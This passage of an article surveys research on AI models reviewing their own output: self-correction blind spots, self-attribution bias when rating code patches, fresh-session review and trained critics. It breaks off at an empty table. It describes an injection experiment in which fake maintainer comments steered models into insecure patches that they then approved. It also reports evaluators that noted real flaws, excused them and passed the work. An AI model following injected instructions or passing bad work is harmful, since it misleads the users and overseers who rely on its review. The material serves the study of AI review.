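Moving the text to a user's turn helped far less with natural errors. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had given to maths and factual questions, then showed each answer to the model that had written it, in a user's turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the answers, depending on the model and question set.

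This range and the 64.5% measure different things. In this test, a natural error is one that the model left uncorrected, so its accuracy on these errors in its own turn is always zero. The blind-spot formula would therefore give 100% for any model that caught even one of them in a user's turn. The useful measure is the share of these errors that the model catches when the text is moved to a user's turn.

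Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 19.0% of planted GSM8K errors when they were in its own turn and 89.5% when they were in the user's. Moving the text to the user's turn therefore let it recover from at least 87% of the planted errors it had missed (70.5 of every 81). For its own mistakes in one collection of maths solutions, that share was 6.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were at least 65% for planted errors and 9.9% for its own.

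The difference probably comes from how each kind of error gets into the text. GPT-4.1 inserted its mistakes into solutions to school problems that the tested models could usually solve. A natural error occurs because the model misread the question, lacked a fact or applied a false rule, and the same weights process the text when it comes back in a user's turn. If a model wrote `<` in the working-days function because it treats that comparison as including the last day, it may well approve the loop wherever the code appears. The same model has a better chance of noticing the error if somebody else changed a correct `<=` to `<`.

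Difficulty also explains part of the gap, but apparently not most of it. When Tsui removed the two sources of olympiad-level problems from the collection of maths solutions, the models still caught only 10.5% to 12.5% of their own errors. Li has proposed that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct (the "Error Depth Hypothesis"). If that is right, planted errors will become a worse substitute for natural ones as authoring models improve.

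Tsui treats the low figures as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The models were small, and nobody told them to look for flaws, so a stronger model with an explicit instruction might do better. But some of the successes may be lucky second attempts unrelated to the change of role, and Tsui's test has no comparison that would rule them out.

The natural errors are the better guide for deciding how to review a model's work. If an author model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and moving its work into a user's turn fixes 10% of the wrong ones, the move corrects two answers. That gain disappears if the model also abandons two of its 80 right answers, and Tsui didn't measure how often that happens. Song argues for reviewing work in a new session, partly on the hypothesis that this removes whatever triggers the blind spot, but didn't measure that effect directly. If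 a new session helps much with natural errors, the change of role is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's recorded reasoning and told the model to find any wrong result in that reasoning. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool's output or a system message that labelled it as memory.

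They tried 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one of the new positions significantly raised the share of replies that explicitly called the claim wrong, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. They used only problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim before anyone asked for an audit, so the rates describe hard cases, not ordinary use.

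Final accuracy changed much less than how often the models identified the claim as wrong. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B identified it as wrong in 16.7% of cases but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. When the claim was repeated as a memory, it identified the error in 70.0% of cases and answered correctly in 80.0%. With the same change, Llama-3.3-70B went from never identifying the error to identifying it in 86.7% of cases, while its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, though with 30 problems only a large change would have been.

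Both models had often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so moving the error to a user's turn mostly changed whether they pointed it out. That is valuable if the reviewer has to list flaws for someone else to fix, but it matters much less if the author will revise the answer anyway.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it inside the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then named it in 23.3% of cases, which suggests that repetition explains little of the gain. But another control weakens the case that the role explains it. When they kept the system message but replaced the "memory" label with a nonsense word, the rate was 30.0%, no better than the 33% to 40% from plain brackets or tags with no role. For this model, the word "memory" seems to have mattered more than the system role.

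Reasoning models again had less to gain from moving the false claim. In a small test, DeepSeek-R1 named the claim every time, wherever it appeared. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B named it in 76.7% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and no other position improved on that significantly.

### Rating one's own patch

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday code review because the models judged code they had actually written. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. It differs from self-preference, which concerns whose text a judge favours, because the text stays the same.

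The models wrote patches for real software issues from SWE-bench and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In the same-turn format, the models received one request for both the patch and the rating. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in an assistant turn and the request for a rating came in the next user message. In the neutral format, the patch appeared in a user turn of a new conversation, described as "a proposed code patch". The official SWE-bench tests determined which patches worked.

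Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Format | AUROC for the model's own patches | Pairs in the wrong order, per hundred |
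|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

Most of the loss came from failing patches, whose ratings rose considerably when the conversation attributed them to the judge. Ratings of working patches rose less. A reviewer with this bias passes bad work more often.

The study is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. According to the caption to the plot of the ratings, GPT-5 judged its own code, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code for comparison. According to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge throughout. Either way, the AUROC values come from one model and are not an average of the ten in the study. The researchers also used only issues that an older model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, because they wanted plenty of plausible but wrong patches. A bias that mainly affects wrong patches would do less damage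 on easier work, where most patches are right.

In a second experiment, on security, Khullar and colleagues added code comments that posed as maintainers' notes and steered the model towards unsafe changes, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as its own work.

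Claude Sonnet 4's bias showed no consistent decline when it rated the insecure patches with more hidden reasoning. The blind spot, by contrast, is small in reasoning models. The two effects may have different causes, since finishing a sum after making an error is a different task from judging a patch already delivered.

In Tsui's benchmark, models showed the blind spot even on text they had never written, as long as it appeared in their own turn. When Khullar and colleagues put one model's patch in another model's turn, however, the inflated ratings often disappeared. The bias was strongest when the judge had written the code itself. In the experiment above, AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributing formats when the patches came from a different model. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches can therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold when the reviewer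 judges its own.

Readers raised two doubts in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Self-Attribution Bias*. One noticed that almost all the judges seemed to score GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative the scores were. That pattern is hard to reconcile with near-perfect separation of good patches from bad, although the AUROC compares patches by a single author and the reader was comparing authors. Another asked how much of the bias came from the process that led up to the patch. The new context removes that history and changes the role at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

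### A label and a new context

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed judge models insecure patches in a new context, with a note attributing them to the judge, a note attributing them to another model, or no note. Each judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The same judges rated a patch as much less risky when it appeared in their own previous turn, even with no statement of authorship.

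Writing "Another model wrote the function above. Find the errors in it" after the working-days function might therefore help little, because the function would still be in an assistant turn, directly after the request that produced it. This is an inference, since Khullar and colleagues tested such notes only in a new context, but Chen and colleagues found something similar when they warned a model that its own reasoning might be wrong. Qwen2.5-72B named the false claim in 16.7% of cases when told to audit its reasoning, but in 3.3% when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors. A warning about its intermediate arithmetic reduced the rate to zero.

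To change what the model receives, the user has to move the function into a user turn of a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also recommend this. In their tests, a judge told "you wrote this" in a new context was about as strict as one told nothing about authorship, so the user doesn't need to hide where the function came from.

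## The same model in a fresh session

Moving the working-days function into a new conversation changes the role of the turn it appears in and removes everything the model wrote leading up to it. Suppose the model introduced its code with the sentence "The loop counts every weekday from start to end." A reviewer in the same conversation reads that sentence just before the loop and may accept it instead of tracing the code. Researchers call this influence of earlier text on later judgement anchoring.

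A new conversation also has a shorter context. According to Anthropic, a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens, and Claude can start to make more mistakes as its context fills.

The weights stay the same, and so do the model's knowledge, false beliefs and habits. But the new session loses some useful information about what the user wants. If the user said earlier that public holidays don't matter, a reviewer that never saw that message may object that the function ignores them.

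A fresh session should therefore help most when the model can recognise the error but its earlier text keeps it from checking for it, and least when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

An early test of the idea came from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their method has four steps:

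1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the checks.

In one example, ChatGPT put Hillary Clinton on a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

The versions of the method differ in what the model sees during the third step. In the joint version, one prompt covers both the questions and the answers, so the model sees the draft throughout. In the two-step version, the model answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, the model answers each question in its own prompt, also without the draft. The experiments used Llama 65B, an early open model, guided by worked examples.

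| Test | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies (score from an automatic fact-checker) | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft improved results on all four tests, but on three of them the gain was smaller than the gain from asking checking questions with the draft in view. The two-step version did about as well as the factored one, so the benefit seems to come from hiding the draft rather than from separating the questions.

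Only about 17% of the people on Llama's lists belonged there, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about them correctly, so it could often answer a separate question correctly even when its draft was wrong. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version also did better with open questions (precision 0.22) than with yes-or-no questions (0.19). A yes-or-no question repeats the draft's claim, which puts part of the draft back into the prompt.

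The factored version also seems to have lost fewer correct entries. On the Wikipedia categories, the average list contained 0.55 correct entries before checking, 0.30 after the joint version and 0.52 after the factored one. This comparison is rough because the published counts for the factored version don't quite match its published precision.

Independent answers help little until something compares them with the draft. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added a step in which the model explicitly checked each answer against the original claim, the score on the biographies rose from 63.7 to 71.4, a bigger gain than hiding the draft had produced. The method suits facts better than code or arguments, where a reviewer usually has to read the work itself to find the flaw.

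### A reviewer that reads the history

A separate reviewer can still anchor on the author's reasoning if it receives the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user revealed a problem's requirements piece by piece. The assistant, GPT-5-mini, often settled on a misreading early and kept to it. Before the assistant's last reply, a second instance of GPT-5-mini wrote out what the user wanted, checked the assistant's work against that specification, and added its findings to the conversation.

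With no help, the assistant solved 16% of the code problems. It solved 53% when the second instance wrote the specification from the user's messages alone, but 11% when the second instance could also see the assistant's messages while writing it. On maths, the assistant solved 60% with no help, 80% when the specification came from the user's messages alone, and 40% when the second instance could also see the assistant's messages. Telling the second instance to use only requirements the user had stated did not close the gap.

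These are single runs on problems chosen because the assistant tended to fail them, so the exact effect sizes mean little. The maths result is also hard to interpret, because in a related experiment 47% of the second instance's maths analyses contained the answer. The code result is easier to interpret. Conversations of this kind last only about eight turns, so anchoring is a better explanation than an overlong context.

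Most of the history was harmless. The researchers took 111 passages that assistants had written in 30 of these conversations and reran the last turn with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But removing some passages had a larger effect, with 16 of them raising or lowering accuracy by at least 25 points. Chance alone would have produced about nine changes that large.

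The same thing happens in ordinary chats. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for code to visualise data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE, instead. With its old reply in context, the model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

In the same study, however, responses became much worse when the model received only the latest message, although 36.4% of user messages could stand on their own. The damage is greatest when the missing history records events. In a simulated customer-service task, the results of diagnostic checks appeared only in the assistant's turns. Three models completed 68% to 79% of the cases with the full history and none without those turns.

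### Cross-Context Review

Those experiments measured how well a model continued a task, not how well it found flaws. Song tested review itself in an experiment on Cross-Context Review, the procedure in which a new session sees only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error, for example, made a function that counts Korean working days include Saturdays.

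The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. Song recalculated the figures below after an audit of the records.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
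| Second self-review | The whole conversation, including the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the second self-review differs significantly from the fresh session. The fresh session scores 1.5 points higher than a single self-review, entirely because of its higher precision. It found slightly fewer of the planted errors, but a larger share of its objections matched one.

The first version of the study put the single self-review's F1 at 24.6% and reported that the fresh session beat it significantly (p = 0.008). That test used only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session matched 56 of the 150 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. The audit then found that 92% of the finding descriptions in one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output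 and dropped the run. The self-review's F1 rose to 27.1%, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26), and Song withdrew the claim.

The revised study makes the narrower claim that a second review helps only if it happens in a fresh session. Even this is uncertain, because the reviewer in the fresh session was seeing the work for the first time. A model that has just listed the obvious errors may leave them out of its second list, which would lower its second score even if it could still detect them. Counting the errors that two reviews find together is fairer. In the first run, the two self-reviews together matched 53 errors. Two fresh sessions together matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song paired.

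Several other differences between the conditions could have moved the scores:

- **Language.** The self-reviews were mostly in Korean, while many of the fresh-session reviews were in English. English may help the model reason, but the scoring program compared each objection with Korean keywords and may have given English reviews too little credit.
- **Matching.** The program credited an objection if it named the right line, even if it described a different problem. Nobody checked its decisions by hand.
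- **The request.** The reviewer could see the original request in every condition except the fresh session with the work alone.

The planted errors also make this a weak test of anchoring. Other sessions had inserted them, so the author's earlier reasoning probably contained little support for them. A fresh session might have a larger advantage on mistakes that the author had convinced itself were correct.

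The fresh session did not find a noticeably different set of errors, either. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 59.9% between a fresh session and a self-review, and 52.2% between two fresh sessions. So changing the conversation changed the findings no more than running the same review twice, as one would expect if the weights largely determine which errors a model can detect.

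Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, repeated the fresh-session review on the same artifacts, with a prompt in Korean and a scoring program better suited to Korean grammar. F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.376. Song attributes the rise to the new scoring program, since the old reviews gained about as much when rescored with it. The 9-point rise is six times the gap between the fresh session and a self-review. The new experiment had no self-review condition, so it can't show whether that gap would remain under the new scoring.

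Song's paper did test a second fresh session that knew nothing of the first. Together, the two sessions found 62% of the planted errors, up from 53% for one, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact and F1 fell to 0.263. Song's explanation, that reviewers invent problems once they run out of real ones, can't be right for this condition because the second reviewer didn't know that the work had already been reviewed. A simpler explanation is that each session raised about five false alarms, so combining their lists roughly doubled the total. The scoring also penalised repeated findings, and without that penalty F1 would have fallen only about half as much.

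### Errors that nobody planted

Nobody appears to have repeated Song's four conditions on natural errors. The closest experiment is by Khullar and colleagues, in which models were better at judging their own patches in a new context than in a later turn. Tsui's small models caught few of their own natural errors even when the errors appeared in a user's turn, but they had no instruction to look for any.

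Song offers one anecdote about natural errors. A fresh session reviewed a draft of the Cross-Context Review paper and reported 15 errors. A later fresh session focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names, which the first session had not questioned. The anecdote includes no self-review for comparison, so it shows only that a fresh session can find real errors and can also miss a whole category of them.

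*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer in everyday use. The reviewer is the same underlying model as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but has a different task. Its comments led to a code change 46% of the time when the code under review was written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% when it was written by people. A model can therefore make useful objections to code written by the same model when it reviews that code as a separate task.

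These percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't include errors that both the coding agent and the reviewer missed. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, whatever the reviewer's computing budget. This could mean that the reviewer has the same blind spots as the coding agent because they are the same model, or that the known bugs in Codex's code were harder to find.

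### What to show the attacker

AI companies advise keeping the author's reasoning away from the reviewer. Anthropic suggests asking for a subagent that does not see the previous discussion. This reviewer doesn't know which trade-offs the author considered, which approaches it rejected or what it assumed. Anthropic presents this as an advantage but gives no measurements. A drawback is that the reviewer may recommend an approach the author rejected for good reason, such as one the user's database doesn't support.

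A reviewer given only the work may lack the facts it needs to judge it. Trębacz and colleagues found that when GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it raised many important objections but also many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

A reviewer can't detect some flaws without knowing the project's context. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a field in a program's output, which looks like routine tidying but breaks other programs that expect the old name. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 58.3% of such project-specific problems by default and 98% when the repository contained written rules about them. The tests were designed around those rules, so the size of the gain is unsurprising, but the reviewer could not have learned the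 rules just by being independent of the author.

In Song's experiment, by contrast, the fresh session did worse with the request than without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057 in the revised study). With reviewers from three other models, withholding the request changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test those differences for significance. Many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were visible in the work itself, so the request had little chance to help. A reviewer does need the request to catch an error like the missing last day in the working-days function.

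A reviewer can receive the requirements without the rest of the conversation. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that works this way. One agent writes the document with the user. When that agent asks for a review, a second agent reads the current document and a statement of the user's writing goal. The second agent can check claims against the source documents, but it cannot see the chat or the log of the writing process. It returns strengths, problems and suggested fixes, which the first agent discusses with the user.

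Amar and colleagues compared the whole system with an ordinary chat assistant in a study of 14 people. Participants felt more ownership of the documents they wrote with the new system. But the ordinary assistant lacked both the reviewer and several other features, so the study doesn't show whether hiding the chat improved the reviews.

The design also depends on who writes the goal statement. Here, a component of the writing agent extracts it from the user's messages and updates it. If that component has adopted the author's misreading of the task, the reviewer will check the document against the same misreading. Roughly this happened in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* when the model that wrote the specification could see the assistant's turns.

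A summary of the conversation can have the same problem. In that study, a model told to condense the history faithfully flagged no errors by the assistant in 340 summaries, and the condensed history did not improve the final answers. Copying the user's messages avoids this. For the working-days function, the attacker would receive the original request, the later remark about public holidays and the code, preferably with a way to run it, but not the author's explanation of the loop.

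Users sometimes refer to what the model wrote, as in "use your second suggestion, but include the last day". The attacker then needs the text of that suggestion, because the message makes no sense without it. It also needs the results of tests or database queries, since they are facts about the task that may appear nowhere else in the conversation.

Letting the reviewer and author exchange questions and answers is riskier. In a pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song had a fresh reviewer question a new session acting as the author, then gave the work and their exchange to a second fresh reviewer. In one case, three of the second reviewer's four new objections were about the author's answers, not the work. Telling the reviewer to ignore the answers reduced the problem only slightly. In the full experiment, reviewers who saw the answers did no better, within the margin of error, than those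 who saw only the questions.

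## Making a critic severe: instructions, calibration and training

A fresh session hides the author's explanation from the reviewer, but it doesn't make the reviewer strict. A model that sees the working-days function in a new conversation can still try one convenient pair of dates, get the right count and approve the code. Developers therefore often also give a separate reviewer demanding instructions, and some train a model specifically to find flaws. If that reviewer catches more than the author did, it may be because the reviewer was stricter rather than because it was separate. An author with the same instructions or training might have done just as well.

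### A separate evaluator that was still lenient

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, described one attempt to build a strict reviewer. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Rajasekaran wanted Claude to build complete applications without human help, but found that agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it even when it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

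Rajasekaran's system divides the work among three agents:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. A generator builds the application one feature at a time and checks its own work before handing it over.
3. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it.

Before each stage of the build, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. For a level editor, the agreement listed 27 criteria.

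The evaluator was lenient at first, even though it was a separate agent. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. Its tests were also superficial, so it missed subtle bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to prevent them. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this.

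Each criterion also had a minimum score, and work that fell below any minimum failed. This stops an attractive layout from making up for a button that does nothing, although a lenient evaluator can still score the button too generously. In a related project on website design, the evaluator also received examples of scored designs so that its standards would match Rajasekaran's.

Rajasekaran concludes that making a separate evaluator sceptical is "far more tractable" than making a generator critical of its own work. This is plausible because a strict prompt for the generator would have to overcome its self-attribution bias, and because a developer can rewrite an evaluator's prompt without affecting how the generator builds. But Rajasekaran bases the claim on engineering experience and reports no experiment in which the generator checked its own work with the same scored examples, minimum scores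 and rounds of prompt revision as the evaluator.

### What the evaluator was worth

Rajasekaran asked a single agent and the full system to build a program for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. The full system's version was playable, though a wall too high to jump blocked the way through a level. The single agent cost $9 and the full system $200, according to Nextpoint's *Article Review*.

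This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The full system's planner had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two versions had different specifications. The full system also had written criteria, browser tests and more than 20 times the budget. Rajasekaran describes only one run of each version.

In the website project, the generator and evaluator were prompted with the same four grading criteria. The generator's first designs, made before any feedback, were already noticeably better than designs made without such a prompt. This suggests that some of the improvement came simply from telling the author what standard its work had to meet.

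The evaluator's value also changed when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. Rajasekaran removed parts of the system one at a time and moved the evaluator's work to the end of the build. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new generator handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button captured no sound.

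Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. The set of tasks that need an evaluator has probably shrunk again since Opus 4.6.

### What stricter wording does

A cleaner test of instructions changes only the agents' prompts. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a code-review system in which one agent writes a review and a separate critic responds to it. The first version had an F1 of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods compared. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug, and a judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

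Changes to the prompts raised F1 to 0.533, the highest of the four. The division of labour stayed the same, so the improvement came from the instructions. But the changes followed a study of failures on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other code.

Models that judge commonly tend to agree. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", in which judges reliably accept right answers but often fail to reject wrong ones. Ordinary voting among several judges doesn't remove the bias, because they share it. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer helps more, but is limited for the same reason. *Beyond Consensus* proposes measuring the bias on answers already known to be right or wrong, then correcting for it.

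For example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and accepts 88% of a new batch. If *a* is the batch's true accuracy, then 0.95*a* + 0.60(1 − *a*) = 0.88, which gives *a* = 0.80. This calibration corrects the accuracy estimate for the whole batch, but identifying which accepted answers are wrong requires improving the judge itself.

Harsher wording can also produce more false objections, and strict code reviewers sometimes reject correct programs. Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) found in *TriAdReview* that the effect depended on the task. They told one reviewer to act as a devil's advocate and another as a "proposal destroyer", then had the author revise. Scores rose by 27.6% on security audits and 20.8% on code, but fell by 7.5% on requirements analysis, where the aim was to cover everything the user needed.

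On that task, the devil's advocate had recommended cutting necessary parts, and the average completeness score dropped from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When Zhou and colleagues told the reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, completeness still dropped, but by less. The reviewers also read at most 3,000 characters of each proposal, which makes it harder to tell whether anything is missing.

The gains are uncertain because each average comes from five runs and the main scorer was the same model as the author. The overall gain was 10.1% with that scorer but 2.7% with a second one, which was the same model as one of the reviewers. A lenient scorer can make criticism look more useful than it is. In *RAudit* (2026), two judges assessed the same responses to 1,000 causal reasoning problems. Criticism appeared to help four of the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but only one when the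 judge was the stronger GPT-5.2.

### Training a model to criticise

Developers had to train models to write critiques before they could rely on prompts. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained OpenAI models on human examples of several tasks at once, mainly summarising one aspect of a text, judging whether a summary had flaws, and describing a flaw. People who received the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone.

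Because a single model learned all the tasks, the critic had the same knowledge as the author. Saunders and colleagues used this to ask whether a model that can recognise a bad answer can also explain what is wrong with it. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and they compared two ways of choosing between them:

- The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate won.
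- The model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that it doesn't put into its critiques. This happened with summaries and satisfiability problems, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed roughly constant as models grew more capable. The model may not have been aware of specific flaws, though. It could have recognised the style of people who tended to write weaker summaries and marked their work down without finding an error.

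Critics can therefore fail in at least two ways. Rajasekaran's evaluator described problems and then excused them, which a minimum score can partly prevent. The models in the 2022 study sometimes judged an answer to be flawed without describing the flaw, and a stricter verdict would do little to help the author fix it.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's rankings of critiques. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe it, most of the training data came from the following procedure:

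1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to train the critic.

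Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT comes close to isolating the effect of training, because both started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Both also received a question and an answer to criticise, so neither was reviewing its own turn. CriticGPT missed far fewer of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger model trained in the ordinary way would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it.

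The results were less clear for natural bugs, meaning those ChatGPT had made by itself. Without an extra search step, CriticGPT's critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, partly because it made fewer objections and a larger share of them were sound. But the version of ChatGPT in the main comparison had received more training than CriticGPT. Compared with a version that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, so training on planted bugs helped critics find natural ones.

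The search step turns severity into a setting. A program generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer lists of objections, which catch more real bugs but also contain more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting best improves the model that the critiques help to train. Human reviewers, who made fewer comments, reported far fewer imaginary bugs than any of the models.

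### Critics that learn alongside the author

An author's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic trained on its early work may become less useful. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, therefore trained the two together. The author is an agent that attempts a task, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site, and a reward model scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate diagnoses. The agent tries again with each one, and the new scores determine the rewards for both the agent and the critic.

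If *s*₀ is the score before the critique and *s*₁ the score after it, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

ln[(1 − *s*₀ + 0.1) / (1 − *s*₁ + 0.1)]

A critique that raises the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of about 0.05, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, nearly six times as much for the same improvement. The formula thus encourages the critic to look for the last flaws in nearly correct work. If the second attempt scores lower than the first, the reward is negative, so the critic is penalized for an objection that makes the agent's work worse.

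The table shows the results for a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on the shopping site and in household tasks, science experiments and web research.

| Task | Reinforcement learning without a critic | With a frozen critic | With a critic that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Web research | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

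On two of the four tasks, the agent did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. With a larger agent, Qwen2.5-7B, this happened only in the science experiments. Li and colleagues blame the critic's outdated feedback. On the shopping site, the agent with the frozen critic did well early in training and then fell behind, which fits this explanation. But the frozen critic seems never to have been trained, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the problem was a critic that had become outdated or one that had never learned the job. The learning critic also always had the attempt's score, which a reviewer of ordinary code does not.

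A critic may need to adapt to its author even when neither is improving. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had models revise writing in response to criticism. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge model rated the criticism higher, but on average the revisions improved little. Larger author models made much better use of the same criticism.

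Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for a particular author. They rewarded it when it identified a real weakness, the author acted on its advice, and that aspect of the text improved. As with CriticGPT, training made up for a large difference in size, and the author's revisions were better with this critic than with an untrained one of 120 billion parameters.

### Training the author to correct itself

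This effort could instead go into the authoring model. In Tsui's experiment, fine-tuning on reasoning traces reduced the blind spot of a small model. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models for intrinsic self-correction within a single conversation.

The obvious way to train a model to correct its own answers is to have it imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar and colleagues found two problems with this approach. The model learns to correct the mistakes in the examples, which differ from the mistakes it makes after training. It can also learn to give its best answer first and barely change it, since that satisfies the training objective equally well.

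Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed simply by improving its first attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α. If both answers are right or both are wrong, there is no bonus.

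The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kumar and colleagues report fixes and harm as shares of all problems, and the rates here are calculated from those figures.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
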